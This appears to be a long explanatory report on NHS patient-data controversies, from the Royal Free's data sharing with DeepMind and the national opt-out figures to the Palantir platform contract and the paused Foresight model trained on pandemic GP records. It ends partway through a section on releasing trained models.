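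Royal Free London's best argument was about safety. It said that the NHS routinely checks new systems on real patient data, and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott agreed that testing mattered. But the need for testing does not explain why the trust had to send everyone's records, or why it could not ask for consent. If a few hundred patients were enough, it might have been practical to ask them. Section 251 was the other possible route, though Powles and Hodson doubted that its regulations fitted a project like this.

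An audit by Linklaters reopened the dispute in 2018 by concluding that the trust had not breached confidence and that testing could count as an aspect of direct care. One of its main arguments was that a breach should be judged by the clinician's conscience, a test that a doctor who shared records in good faith to make a kidney alert safe would pass. Caldicott disagreed in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* (2019), arguing that the test should be what patients would reasonably expect. Under her test, staff intentions matter much less, because the patient with the broken wrist would have been surprised whatever the staff intended.

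Caldicott had no power to rule on the common law, and no court has decided the question. The ICO closed the case in July 2019, saying that it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then processing data. That left other hospitals without a clear answer. In *Common law duty of confidentiality* (Denham, 2018), the Information Commissioner told Caldicott that she knew of no guidance on how to introduce such technology without breaching confidence. By 2019 the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, was working on some. A later National Data Guardian, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, still objected to describing work such as population health management as direct care, saying that "calling something 'direct care' does not make it so."

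### What happened to access

The clearest change was to the contract. In November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced the 2015 agreement, which still had almost a year to run, with a much more detailed one lasting five years. DeepMind published redacted versions of this contract and of its later ones with other hospitals. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* it admitted that the first agreement should have been more specific and that it had been a mistake not to publicise the work. The new contract came about six months after the *New Scientist* report, during the ICO's investigation, and it dealt with the faults critics had named, so the scandal very likely caused it. Powles and Hodson, replying to DeepMind's objections, read the early replacement as a sign that both parties knew the original deal was untenable.

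DeepMind had announced another safeguard, a panel of independent reviewers, in February 2016, two months before the story broke. In 2018 the panel warned that the company might gain too much monopoly power from the data systems that came with Streams. When DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would move to Google, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for a global project.

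Imperial College Healthcare and Taunton and Somerset had also agreed to use Streams before the ruling, and Yeovil District Hospital joined later. DeepMind supplied the app essentially free for the first five years, which made it easier to accept.

Each hospital had to agree to transfer its contract when DeepMind's health team moved to Google, a move completed in September 2019. *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (Digital Health, 2019) reports that five of the six agreed. Yeovil let its agreement end because it had found that it did not need Streams. Taunton transferred its contract but had already stopped using the app after a pilot. Neither hospital gave privacy as a reason. The hospitals remained the data controllers, but the transfer was awkward for DeepMind, which had spent three years assuring patients that Google would not get their records.

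In 2021, while moving health staff to other divisions, Google announced that it would close Streams, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. The Royal Free had stopped using the app to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, and stopped using it entirely by the end of January 2023. Declining use and a reorganisation at Google explain the closure better than the regulator's ruling, which had not ended the project.

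### The claim for 1.6 million patients

Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records were in the data, claiming misuse of private information. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole group without each member having to join. English law allows this only if all the members have "the same interest" in the claim.

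The Supreme Court had made that condition hard to meet in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021. Both sides accepted that every one of the 1.6 million people needed a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore had to consider the weakest possible claimant, whom the parties called the "lowest common denominator". This might be someone who had made one brief visit for a trivial complaint and then talked about it publicly, and who might have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the record. Someone with years of treatment on file would have a much stronger claim, but could not rely on those details in a claim made for everybody.

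The High Court threw out the case in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges did not find that the sharing had been lawful, and they said the judgment was not about whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if it was not too late to bring them, but few people would go to court alone over data sharing that had caused them no visible harm. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) predicts that the decision will end this type of case. For a company considering a similar agreement, the risk of paying damages to a whole hospital's patients is now small, so enforcement depends mainly on the regulator.

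### Eye scans, veterans' records and the American question

DeepMind did use data from other NHS hospitals for AI research. An eye doctor at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London approached the company in July 2015, the same month the Royal Free's clinicians did, to ask whether deep learning could diagnose two common causes of sight loss. Moorfields supplied one million anonymised eye scans. Moorfields approved work on anonymised data in October 2015, and the first part of an approval for pseudonymised data followed in June 2016, when the researchers published their protocol. University College London Hospitals supplied 700 anonymised scans for a project on planning radiotherapy for head and neck cancer.

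DeepMind received de-identified data from Moorfields for AI research, after an ethics review and with a stated purpose. From the Royal Free it received names, histories and free-text notes for an app that involved no AI, because the trust classed the work as care and so did not seek the approvals that research requires. This contrast is a problem for the view that AI training is the use that needs the most control. The scandal explains little of the better arrangements at Moorfields, since that hospital had approved the use of anonymised scans six months before the *New Scientist* report. Powles and Hodson still objected that DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on data from a public service, and that the terms of the agreements were not public as of October 2016.

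The kidney research that DeepMind had planned for the Royal Free went ahead with American data. In 2019 DeepMind published a model that predicted acute kidney injury, trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google with some NHS partnerships* mentions the department's help with predicting when patients will deteriorate. Unlike Streams, the model learned from past cases. Most American veterans are men, so it learned from relatively few women, and a British hospital would have to test it on its own patients before relying on it.

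The scandal may have driven the research abroad, but the evidence is circumstantial. DeepMind had approval to study kidney injury in London, a public dispute followed, and the finished model used American records. The company also had reason to be careful, because its own reviewers had warned in 2017 that public suspicion of Google could delay or undermine useful work.

The evidence does not establish that the scandal was the cause. DeepMind says it gave up the London research in 2015, before the public knew how many records it held, because of what clinicians needed and the size of its team. It wrote that account after the dispute, when it had an interest in presenting the decision as a practical one, and the 2016 plans suggest it had not entirely abandoned the idea. But DeepMind continued its research with Moorfields and University College London Hospitals throughout the affair, so the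 scandal did not close the NHS to it. The veterans' records were also attractive because they came from a national hospital system, while the Royal Free had three hospitals, and because American law places few limits on the use of de-identified records.

A dated record of why DeepMind chose the veterans' data could settle whether the dispute influenced that choice, particularly if it showed that the company had still intended to use Royal Free records after April 2016. Without such a record, we can say only that the dispute may have made returning to the trust less attractive. DeepMind did say that it hoped to do research there "when the time is right".

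## Opt-outs after the 2021 GP data plan and the Palantir contract

A patient who disliked the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind in 2016 had to object directly to the hospital trust. Since 2018 patients have had the national data opt-out, and many have used it to protest. The number of opt-outs rose by 1,275,153 in June 2021, after the NHS announced a new plan to collect GP records. In 2026 it rose by about 60,000 in four months, during a dispute over Palantir, the American data-analytics company whose software the NHS uses to connect its records. The opt-out does not apply to that software, so people who opted out because of Palantir removed their records from some research datasets but not from the platform.

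### The 2021 plan to collect GP records

In May 2021 NHS Digital announced a scheme called GP Data for Planning and Research. From 1 July it would collect coded records from every GP practice in England, including diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and update them daily. Software would replace names and NHS numbers with codes before the data left the practice. Planners and approved researchers could then apply to use the records, much as they could have under care.data. Patients had about seven weeks to object, and NHS Digital did not write to each household.

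The number of national opt-outs grew by only about 120,000 between December 2018 and June 2021, then by more than ten times as much in a month. The GP data plan almost certainly caused the jump. Daily counts in NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* begin on 12 May 2021 because NHS staff expected some reaction to the notice and wanted to monitor its effect.

Patients would have needed a Type 1 objection to keep their records out of the new collection, because a national opt-out alone would not have been enough. Many organisations were also not yet following the national opt-out, because the NHS had extended the 2020 deadline for applying it during the pandemic, eventually to 31 July 2022.

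Ministers first moved the start of the collection to 1 September, then on 19 July replaced the date with conditions. NHS Digital would have to clear the backlog of opt-outs, run a campaign to inform patients, and build a secure data environment where researchers could work without taking copies. It would also have to be able to delete the records of anyone who opted out after the upload, which care.data's original design had not allowed. These conditions match people's objections, which is good evidence that the protest stopped the plan. The NHS still had no central database of patient records in October 2026, according to *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The NHS did have an emergency collection of GP records for pandemic research, which later supplied the training data for a model called Foresight.

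### How many people have opted out

| Date | National data opt-outs | Share of patients registered with a GP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2018 | 1,602,910 | 2.71% |
| 7 March 2019 | 1,639,012 | 2.74% |
| 1 June 2021 | 1,757,764 | 2.89% |
| 1 July 2021 | 3,032,917 | 4.97% |
| 1 May 2023 | 3,342,755 | 5.35% |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104 | 5.40% |

The 2018 and 2019 figures are from *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021), in which the patient group use MY data copied NHS Digital's tables. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, July 2021* (2021) gives the July 2021 total and the increase since June, and the June figure is the difference between them. The last two rows are from NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2023* (2023) and the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*. NHS Digital changed its counting method in June 2020 and advises caution when comparing figures from before and after that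 date, but a change of method could not account for the jump in 2021.

The November 2024 total of 3,619,104 opt-outs does not match the reported rate of 5.40% of registered patients. Together they imply that England had 67 million registered patients, compared with about 62.5 million in May 2023. The total probably includes people who have died, because an opt-out stays on the system after death, while the dashboard excludes them from the rate. If so, the rate is the better guide, and it hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

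James Frith, the minister for health innovation, compared the Palantir dispute with the 2021 plan when he wrote to MPs on 21 August 2026. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* reports his claim that the plan had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. The lower number conflicts with official figures, which put the rate at 2.71% in July 2018, soon after the opt-out began, and 2.89% in June 2021. The early rate was that high because NHS Digital had automatically converted the objections that patients made during and after the care.data dispute.

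Frith's figure might be right for people who had actively chosen the national opt-out by June 2021. Without the converted objections, they were well under 1% of patients. But he used the figure as the starting point for a rise to above 5%, a rate that includes the converted objections. When the rate is counted the same way throughout, the 2021 plan raised it by about 70%, not fivefold. The rate passed 5% only after July 2021.

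In the same letter, Frith described a spike of about 20,000 opt-outs when the government announced the new Palantir platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before he wrote. An average of about 500 people a day were opting out in 2026, compared with about 42,500 a day in June 2021. The recent increase is about 0.1% of the population, so if nothing else changed, the opt-out rate is now about 5.5%.

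### What the platform does, and why people object to it

In November 2023 NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir to supply the NHS Federated Data Platform, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. The platform shows data from a hospital's existing systems together, so a manager scheduling operations can see the waiting list, free beds and theatre timetable in one place. Each hospital trust and each board that plans local services has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version, which receives data without names or NHS numbers from local organisations.

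Palantir has said that hospitals using its platform recorded 117,000 additional operations. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, told MPs that nobody could yet tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, explained that one difficulty with the figures is that software can shorten a waiting list quickly by finding people on it who have died or already had treatment, but this does not mean that the remaining patients will be seen any sooner. He thought that hospitals still relying on spreadsheets and paper had gained most.

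Many objections concern the supplier. Campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement. Others worry that the NHS will be unable to stop using one company's software, or question whether it awarded the contract fairly. These concerns differ from the complaints about care.data, which were mainly that patients had not been told and that insurers might benefit. Someone could accept a hospital combining its records and universities studying them, but still object to Palantir's involvement.

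The platform also has no national GP records. Ministers told MPs in 2023 that it would not include them. They probably had the 2021 opt-outs in mind, though the government also had other strong reasons for caution, since GPs are the controllers of those records. In February 2026 a Palantir executive sent a health minister a briefing note that argued for including GP data but warned that "the politics is not straightforward". The legal campaign group Foxglove, which opposes the contract, obtained the note (Campbell, 2026, *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*). Some local systems do hold GP data, including the one that Greater Manchester built for itself.

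### The error about who could see the records

NHS England collects some data in identifiable form, such as records of cancer waiting times, through a part of the platform called the National Data Integration Tenant. It wrote a data protection impact assessment for the tenant, the kind of risk study that the Royal Free completed too late. According to the assessment, only NHS England staff could see identifiable records there. The National Data Guardian and the ICO reviewed the assessment.

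In fact, outside engineers also had access. After press reports, Nicola Byrne, the current Guardian, said in a statement of 3 June 2026 that her office had not known this and had asked NHS England to explain. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* apologised for the error. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to support the system around the clock, and as of 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access to particular datasets for particular tasks. NHS England said that the engineers did not routinely look at patients' records and could not use them for their own purposes, and that its staff checked the access logs every month.

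Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible health minister, told the Health and Social Care Committee she was "very sorry", according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). She called the problem a documentation error that had not weakened the platform's controls. News coverage resumed at the end of July, after the National Data Guardian (2026) updated her statement to say she could not independently verify whether the engineers needed their access.

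Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) described paperwork that had failed to disclose the access, but NHS England's website had said that authorised supplier staff could be given access. None of these disclosures showed that Palantir had copied records or trained a model on them. The error in the paperwork still mattered, because the National Data Guardian and the ICO had been asked to judge the safeguards from a document that described them wrongly.

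### Why opting out does not remove anyone from the platform

In April 2026, Zubir Ahmed, Gill's predecessor, told an MP in a written answer that the national opt-out "does not currently apply" to the platform because none of its products has a purpose that requires it (Ahmed 2026, in *NHS*). If a product did have such a purpose, the data controller would have to apply the opt-out. The Department of Health and Social Care had said in an earlier answer that opt-outs would apply to the platform "where applicable", which could easily have led patients to expect the opt-out to cover more of it.

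Byrne, the National Data Guardian, gave a fuller explanation in a June statement. She wrote that the platform was being used only to support the delivery of care, and that the opt-out covered only research, planning and other secondary uses. Her office deleted this passage on 28 July, saying it was outside the scope of the statement and might have caused confusion.

It was also hard to reconcile with NHS England's use of the national version of the platform for planning, one of the two purposes that the opt-out names. A better explanation is that names and NHS numbers are removed, since the opt-out covers only confidential patient information. But that does not account for the identifiable records that NHS England holds in the National Data Integration Tenant before de-identifying them, and Ahmed did not say which rule exempts those.

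Opting out in protest can remove a patient's data from research without stopping its use on Palantir's platform. Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented head teacher with acromegaly, reads about Palantir and opts out through the NHS App. If her hospital uses the platform to schedule operations, it will still use her details for that. But a university team with section 251 approval to follow named patients with her disorder through their hospital records will no longer receive her data. The national register of cancers and rare diseases will keep her data, because it has a separate opt-out that she may never have heard of.

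The opt-out lets patients choose which purposes their data is used for, but no national setting lets them agree to research and refuse Palantir, the company that protesters in 2026 object to. A reasonable argument against offering such a setting is that a hospital cannot easily run its operating theatres on one system for most patients and another for a few, and a patient missing from the main list might be overlooked. A public body that wants to keep people's trust could instead change the supplier, which would meet the objection without removing anybody's records.

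Other patients have objected to the platform itself. By September 2026, more than 44,000 people had filed objections under article 21 of the UK GDPR (Stanciuc, 2026, *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*). Article 21 lets people tell an organisation to stop using their data, and the organisation must stop unless it has a strong enough reason to continue. The campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated the filings, and NHS England said it would respond to them under data protection law. The health charity MedAct counted more than 85,000 formal complaints to hospitals. These routes don't reduce the data available for research, but they depend on the NHS agreeing. A petition for a separate opt-out, UK Parliament's *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, had 2,261 signatures at one count, short of the 10,000 needed for a government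 reply.

Frith accepted that the dispute could damage research and planning. He told MPs that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data, and that the government's ten-year health plan might not deliver its benefits "if patients stop sharing their data". Yet he attributed the 60,000 opt-outs to greater media interest rather than anything the programme had done. Some of the coverage was about NHS England's own error, so the two causes are hard to separate. The NHS publishes opt-out counts for every Wednesday, which could show whether the rise began before or after the June disclosures.

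### The decision to end the contract in 2029

The contract started in March 2024 with a first term of three years. Politicians and the press often refer to a "break clause" in 2027, but Ben Coleman, a member of the Health and Social Care Committee, argued at its hearing in June that this was misleading. As he understood it, the contract would end in March 2027 unless the government chose to extend it by two years, after which it could be extended twice more, by a year each time. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was not going to extend the contract.

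By June 2026 ministers were reviewing the contract (Reuters, *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause*, 2026). MPs had called the NHS's reliance on Palantir a weakness (Constantin, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, 2026). In July the Health and Social Care Committee urged the government to find another system by the spring for the sake of public confidence (Morning Star, *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*, 2026). It was one of two select committees to recommend against extending the contract.

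The practical argument was about how hard it would be to leave Palantir. Hennessy had told the committee that its product was an all-in-one package, and that hospitals that had built everything on it from scratch were most at risk of lock-in. Frith replied that the NHS owned the data models and products built on the platform and could move them elsewhere. He also warned that normal procurement would probably take too long for a new supplier to be ready by March 2027.

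On 16 November 2026 Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's NHS contract, which will now end in March 2029. It could have ended as early as March 2027 or as late as March 2031. The NHS will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027, a process that should take 18 months, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS contract in 2029, not now*. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Campaigners claimed a victory in Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), while Palantir called the news good for patients and the NHS.

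The protests probably helped bring the contract's end forward from 2031, though Frith's stated reason was over-dependence on one supplier. The procurement timetable is the more likely reason the contract did not end in 2027. The announcement does not reduce the data that hospitals put on the platform, and a new supplier would have to handle the same records. An independent evaluation by Imperial College London will deliver its final report in 2029, which may be too late to influence the choice of a successor.

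### How opt-outs can distort research

Opt-outs could cause noticeable selection bias even at about the current rate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a condition, a true rate of 1%. If 20% of them opt out, perhaps because they regard the condition as especially private, and 4.85% of everyone else does, the overall opt-out rate is 5%, close to the real one. The condition's rate in the remaining data would be about 0.84%.

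| | With the condition | Without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Opt out | 200 | 4,802 | 5,002 |
| Remain in the data | 800 | 94,198 | 94,998 |

A researcher would count 800 cases among 94,998 people, a rate of 0.84%. This is the true rate multiplied by the share of people with the condition who stay, divided by the share of everyone who stays (1% × 0.80 ÷ 0.95). The measured rate matches the true rate only when people with and without the condition opt out equally often.

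An AI model trained on these records to estimate a person's risk would tend to put it about a sixth too low. Its developers might not notice, because they often take evaluation data from the same dataset, where the same people are missing. Other findings could still be accurate. For example, if smoking doubles the odds of having the condition, the remaining records will still show this as long as smokers and non-smokers opt out equally often among people with the condition, and equally often among people without it. If smokers with the condition are especially likely to opt out, the effect of smoking will look smaller than it is.

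The 60,000 opt-outs of 2026 would hardly change the result. They add roughly 100 people per 100,000, and if people with the condition were again four times as likely as average to leave, the measured rate would still round to 0.84%. Frith was right to call the increase small for national statistics, unless the new opt-outs are concentrated among people with particular illnesses.

Opt-outs can distort local studies more than national ones. In March 2019 the opt-out rate was over 10% in Oldham and 0.3% in Bradford City. Suppose 1% of people in both places have a condition, and they are four times as likely as average to opt out. About 40% of people with the condition in Oldham would then opt out, and researchers would find a rate of about 0.67% there, compared with 0.99% in Bradford. They might look for a protective factor in Oldham, even though opt-outs caused the whole difference.

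In the same 2019 figures, 1% of GP practices accounted for 16% of all opt-outs, and 0.4% accounted for 10%. If those 0.4% were of average size, about two thirds of their patients had opted out. So many people are unlikely to have decided this separately. Some practices may have registered objections for their patients in bulk, or pressed them strongly to object. The missing patients in such places need not be any sicker than those who remain, but a study of the area would lack data on much of a neighbourhood.

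Opt-out rates varied less by age than by place, ranging from 1.7% to 4.3% across age groups. The official statistics also cover gender and, since January 2023, area deprivation. Researchers can use them to correct some of the error by giving more weight to the remaining people from groups with many opt-outs. But the statistics do not break opt-outs down by diagnosis. The 20% in the example is an assumption, and replacing it with a real figure for diabetes or depression would require the records of the people who had opted out.

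Survey evidence on why people opt out is suggestive but weak. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, against 52% of respondents on average. They were also more likely to use the NHS App, and 42% supported the use of patient data to develop digital tools, against 35% overall. These findings may suggest that many people opt out because they are cautious and want control, and that some might opt back in if they trusted the arrangements.

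However, the tracker also found that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out, more than seven times the official rate for the whole population. Women in the survey were less likely than men to report opting out, while the official statistics show the reverse. Many respondents may have misremembered or been thinking of some other privacy setting. The people who believe they have opted out may therefore not be the same people who are missing from the data.

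The most direct way to measure the bias that opt-outs cause in a real study is to run the same analysis twice, once on complete records and once without the people who opted out. Researchers who receive data with the opt-outs already applied cannot do this. NHS England could run this comparison on the records it holds in full, and publish the difference for common conditions without releasing anyone's data.

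The national opt-out does not apply to de-identified records, which many studies use. Studies that need identifiable information, for example to link a hospital admission to a later death in another register, are most at risk of losing patients' data. Opt-outs may also affect research on doctors' written notes, which are hard to de-identify. Developers who train language models on these notes could therefore lose more patients to opt-outs than researchers who use coded records.

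## The Foresight model trained on pandemic records

In May 2025 researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training an AI model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England. They did the work inside NHS England's secure data environment, and neither the records nor the model left it. Some of the records came from GPs, who had supplied them under a legal order for use against Covid-19. The GPs' national bodies objected that nobody had told them about the model, and NHS England paused the project by early June. It was still paused when the researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026.

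### How a language model reads a medical history

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. NHS England compares Foresight to auto-complete in its *Foresight AI case study*.

GPs and hospitals already store most events as standard codes. The researchers put each patient's codes in date order and treat each code as a word. Suppose the record of Ruth Calder, the invented head teacher, lists carpal tunnel syndrome, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, a brain scan and then acromegaly. During training, the model receives the first four events and gives a probability to each of about 40,000 types of event that could come next. If it gives acromegaly only 0.1%, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability after a history like hers. Training does the same for every event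 in every record, so the model learns medical patterns without anyone writing them as rules.

To look further ahead, the model can pick an event at random according to its probabilities, add that event to the history and predict again. If researchers run this 1,000 times for one patient and 80 runs include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8%. They can compare such estimates with what happened to patients whose records they kept out of training.

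An earlier version, described in *Foresight* (2022), learned from hospital records, including doctors' written notes. The national version uses only codes, but many more of them. NHS England counts over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, while the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give about 8 billion. According to ZME Science, the researchers built the national version on Llama 2, a language model Meta had released publicly.

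The lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson of UCL, argued in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a model must be trained on every kind of patient to help them all. That requires a large dataset because some diseases are rare. If acromegaly affects 60 people in a million, a dataset of 1.5 million patients would include about 90 people with the disease, and a dataset of 57 million would include about 3,400. But the national data had no blood tests, scans or notes, and NHS England described them as "broad but shallow".

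### Why the doctors objected

England has an emergency national collection of GP records but no permanent one, because care.data and the 2021 plan both failed. In 2020 the government directed NHS Digital to collect coded GP records for the response to Covid-19, and the law required every practice to supply them, according to NHS Digital's *IGARD minutes* (2020). Patients could keep their records out by making a Type 1 objection. The national data opt-out did not apply, because NHS Digital classed the data researchers saw as not identifiable, according to medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a reformatted copy of the official list of data releases.

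The British Medical Association (BMA) and the RCGP deal with NHS England on data through a joint GP IT committee, which wrote to question whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research were being used to train an AI model (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said GPs were the data controllers for their patients' records and wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

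The doctors did not oppose using GP records for other research. The BMA fully supported expanding OpenSAFELY, an Oxford system for analysing GP records, beyond Covid-19, as Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports. The doctors objected to Foresight because of the promise that had come with the data, and because they learned of the project only after it began.

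Whether Foresight broke that promise depends on what counts as Covid-19 research. The researchers noted in their slides that the data were available only for such research, and they tested the model on "direct and indirect" outcomes of the disease. A heart attack in someone who had avoided hospital during lockdown could count as an indirect outcome, and predicting it would require the patient's earlier history. But the researchers trained the model to predict every type of event, and the launch publicity gave heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples without linking them to the pandemic. The campaign group medConfidential alleges in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the press briefing left out the Covid-only limit, and that someone added it to web pages after the scandal broke. On 15 May, after the launch but before the pause, NHS England described the project as predicting outcomes "following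 the COVID-19 pandemic".

### The approval the project had and the one it lacked

The researchers worked on Foresight under an agreement that NHS Digital had made in 2020 with a consortium of universities studying Covid-19 and heart disease, and did not apply to NHS England separately. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), led the consortium. Teams sent proposals to the consortium's oversight board. According to a written answer to Parliament, each project needed approval from both NHS England's representative on the board and the board as a whole. The consortium also had to keep a list of its projects and report to NHS England every quarter.

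Research teams normally apply to NHS England itself, which consults its Advisory Group for Data. This panel has independent and NHS members and publishes its minutes. If the application includes GP data, a second panel with BMA and RCGP members also reviews it. In a complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential argued that Foresight should have gone to both panels, and said it could find no mention of the project in either panel's minutes.

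NHS England replied that the panel of GPs' representatives had reviewed the agreement. Both accounts can be true, because the panel discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and medConfidential dates the start of Foresight to 2023. The doctors had therefore discussed a programme of Covid-19 research before anyone proposed to train a generative model under it.

Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords in June 2025 that the agreement was older than the Advisory Group for Data. That explains why the group had not examined the agreement at the outset, but not why nobody referred Foresight to the group, which discussed the agreement in February 2024, when the project was under way. NHS England staff briefed the group about the model only after the launch. They called this use of data "novel" and said that other researchers might want to do the same, according to NHS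 England's *AGD minutes* (2025) for 15 May.

### The pause and the eight other projects

On 5 June, NHS England's representative told the advisory group that it had paused Foresight because the doctors' committee asked it to. Its data protection officer also began a review (NHS England's *AGD minutes*, 2025). The scandal clearly caused the pause. NHS England could act quickly because the data and the model were on its own system, whereas its predecessor had spent months in 2014 chasing old copies of hospital data.

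At the same meeting, the representative reported that NHS England had already barred the consortium from starting new projects under the agreement, which ended the separate approval route. The cause of this decision is less certain. The minutes give no date or reason for it, and the register shows the agreement ending in May 2026, so NHS England may have been winding it down anyway. But NHS England also sent the consortium's last eight proposals to the advisory group, which it seems unlikely to have done without the dispute.

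On 12 June, the group judged whether Covid-19 was central enough to each project to justify using the pandemic GP data. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records the group's views.

| Subject of the project | Advisory group's view |
|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer screening in people with severe mental illness | Supported |
| Emergency visits for dental problems | Not supported, two members in favour |
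| Care of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | Supported |
| Stroke and dementia | Supported |
| Statins and blood thinners after a stroke | Not supported, two in favour if the team justified the link to Covid-19 |
| Detection of aortic disease | Not supported, two members in favour |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported |
| Emergency hospital use in the last year of life | Not supported, one member unsure |

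The group therefore supported four of the eight proposals and declined to support the other four, although medConfidential's complaint describes the unsupported projects as the majority. The group also said that none of the proposals made clear which datasets the team would use. It had to ask whether any of them involved AI, so its doubts about scope did not concern AI. Its advice was not binding. According to medConfidential, the consortium rewrote its case, and the group looked at the projects again and advised NHS England to review any later changes carefully.

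The group's decision on the stroke and dementia project is the best clue to how it might have treated Foresight. The group accepted that project's aim of improving models that predict a patient's risk, but told the team to concentrate on Covid-19 and asked whether the model had a commercial side. The group might have approved a narrower Foresight on similar terms. According to medConfidential, HDR UK has never submitted Foresight to the group and has not explained why.

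### What the regulator decided

The doctors' committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. The BMA then complained, according to medConfidential, which filed its own complaint on 6 July 2025. The ICO seems not to have published its findings. In September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight from someone who had requested it.

According to medConfidential, a party to the dispute, HDR UK told the ICO that it was not a data controller and that NHS England had made the decisions. medConfidential says the ICO agreed that NHS England was the controller, which removed the basis for the complaint against HDR UK. It says the ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's word that it was, but found that the project had not followed NHS England's own rules.

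The August 2026 preprint reopened the question of who had been in control. It said that researchers who wanted the data should contact the data science centre first, and it credited one author, a senior figure at HDR UK, with coordinating approvals. medConfidential argues that this proves HDR UK acted as a gatekeeper and misled the regulator. The evidence is weaker than that, because an organisation can receive enquiries and coordinate paperwork without making the final decision, and NHS England's representative had to approve every project. How closely the representative examined Foresight would matter more, but no published record shows this.

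Meanwhile, government directions issued in February 2026 require NHS England to share the pandemic GP data for health research unrelated to Covid-19, subject to conditions that include explicit consent given by the patient or on the patient's behalf, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). When the plan emerged, doctors' representatives worried that reusing the records would damage trust, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The change helps long-term studies whose volunteers have agreed to share their GP records. It does not help a model like Foresight, which needs the records of a whole population whose consent has not been sought.

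### The preprint and the claims of 2025

In their preprint, the researchers could describe the data, the method and their planned tests, but they could not report results. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they explain that by the time of the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, generated predictions for the test patients and calculated summary measures of accuracy. But they had not yet asked NHS England's output checkers to clear those figures, and after the pause they could not retrieve them.

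This raised the question of what the researchers and their backers had relied on in May 2025. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) gives the team three options: produce checked results, admit that the press release had no basis, or admit that results had left the environment without checks.

That list leaves out a likelier explanation for most of the claims, that they were hopes based on the project's design. The press release said that the model "could" identify high-risk groups, which a reader could take as a statement of purpose. medConfidential has the better case on some other claims, which went further. The British Heart Foundation announced that because the data covered the whole population, the model "can make unbiased predictions" about everyone. Coverage alone cannot establish that, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has a short record, and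 the model may treat missing diagnoses as a sign of good health. NHS England's case study claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", though nobody outside the team had seen a checked result.

HDR UK has maintained that all its projects went through a proper approval process, and its AI strategy still lists Foresight among its work supporting AI. According to medConfidential, HDR UK said in July 2025 that it had already responded to the group's concerns. The preprint says that fulfilling the model's potential will take transparent governance and rigorous evaluation in real clinics.

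### Why a trained model is hard to release

NHS England's output checkers can deal with a table fairly easily because they know what every number in it means and can look at them all. For example, a researcher might want to publish a table of women with acromegaly by county and age group. If one cell contains the number 2, the checker can ask the researcher to merge it with the next cell, because somebody might recognise the two women.

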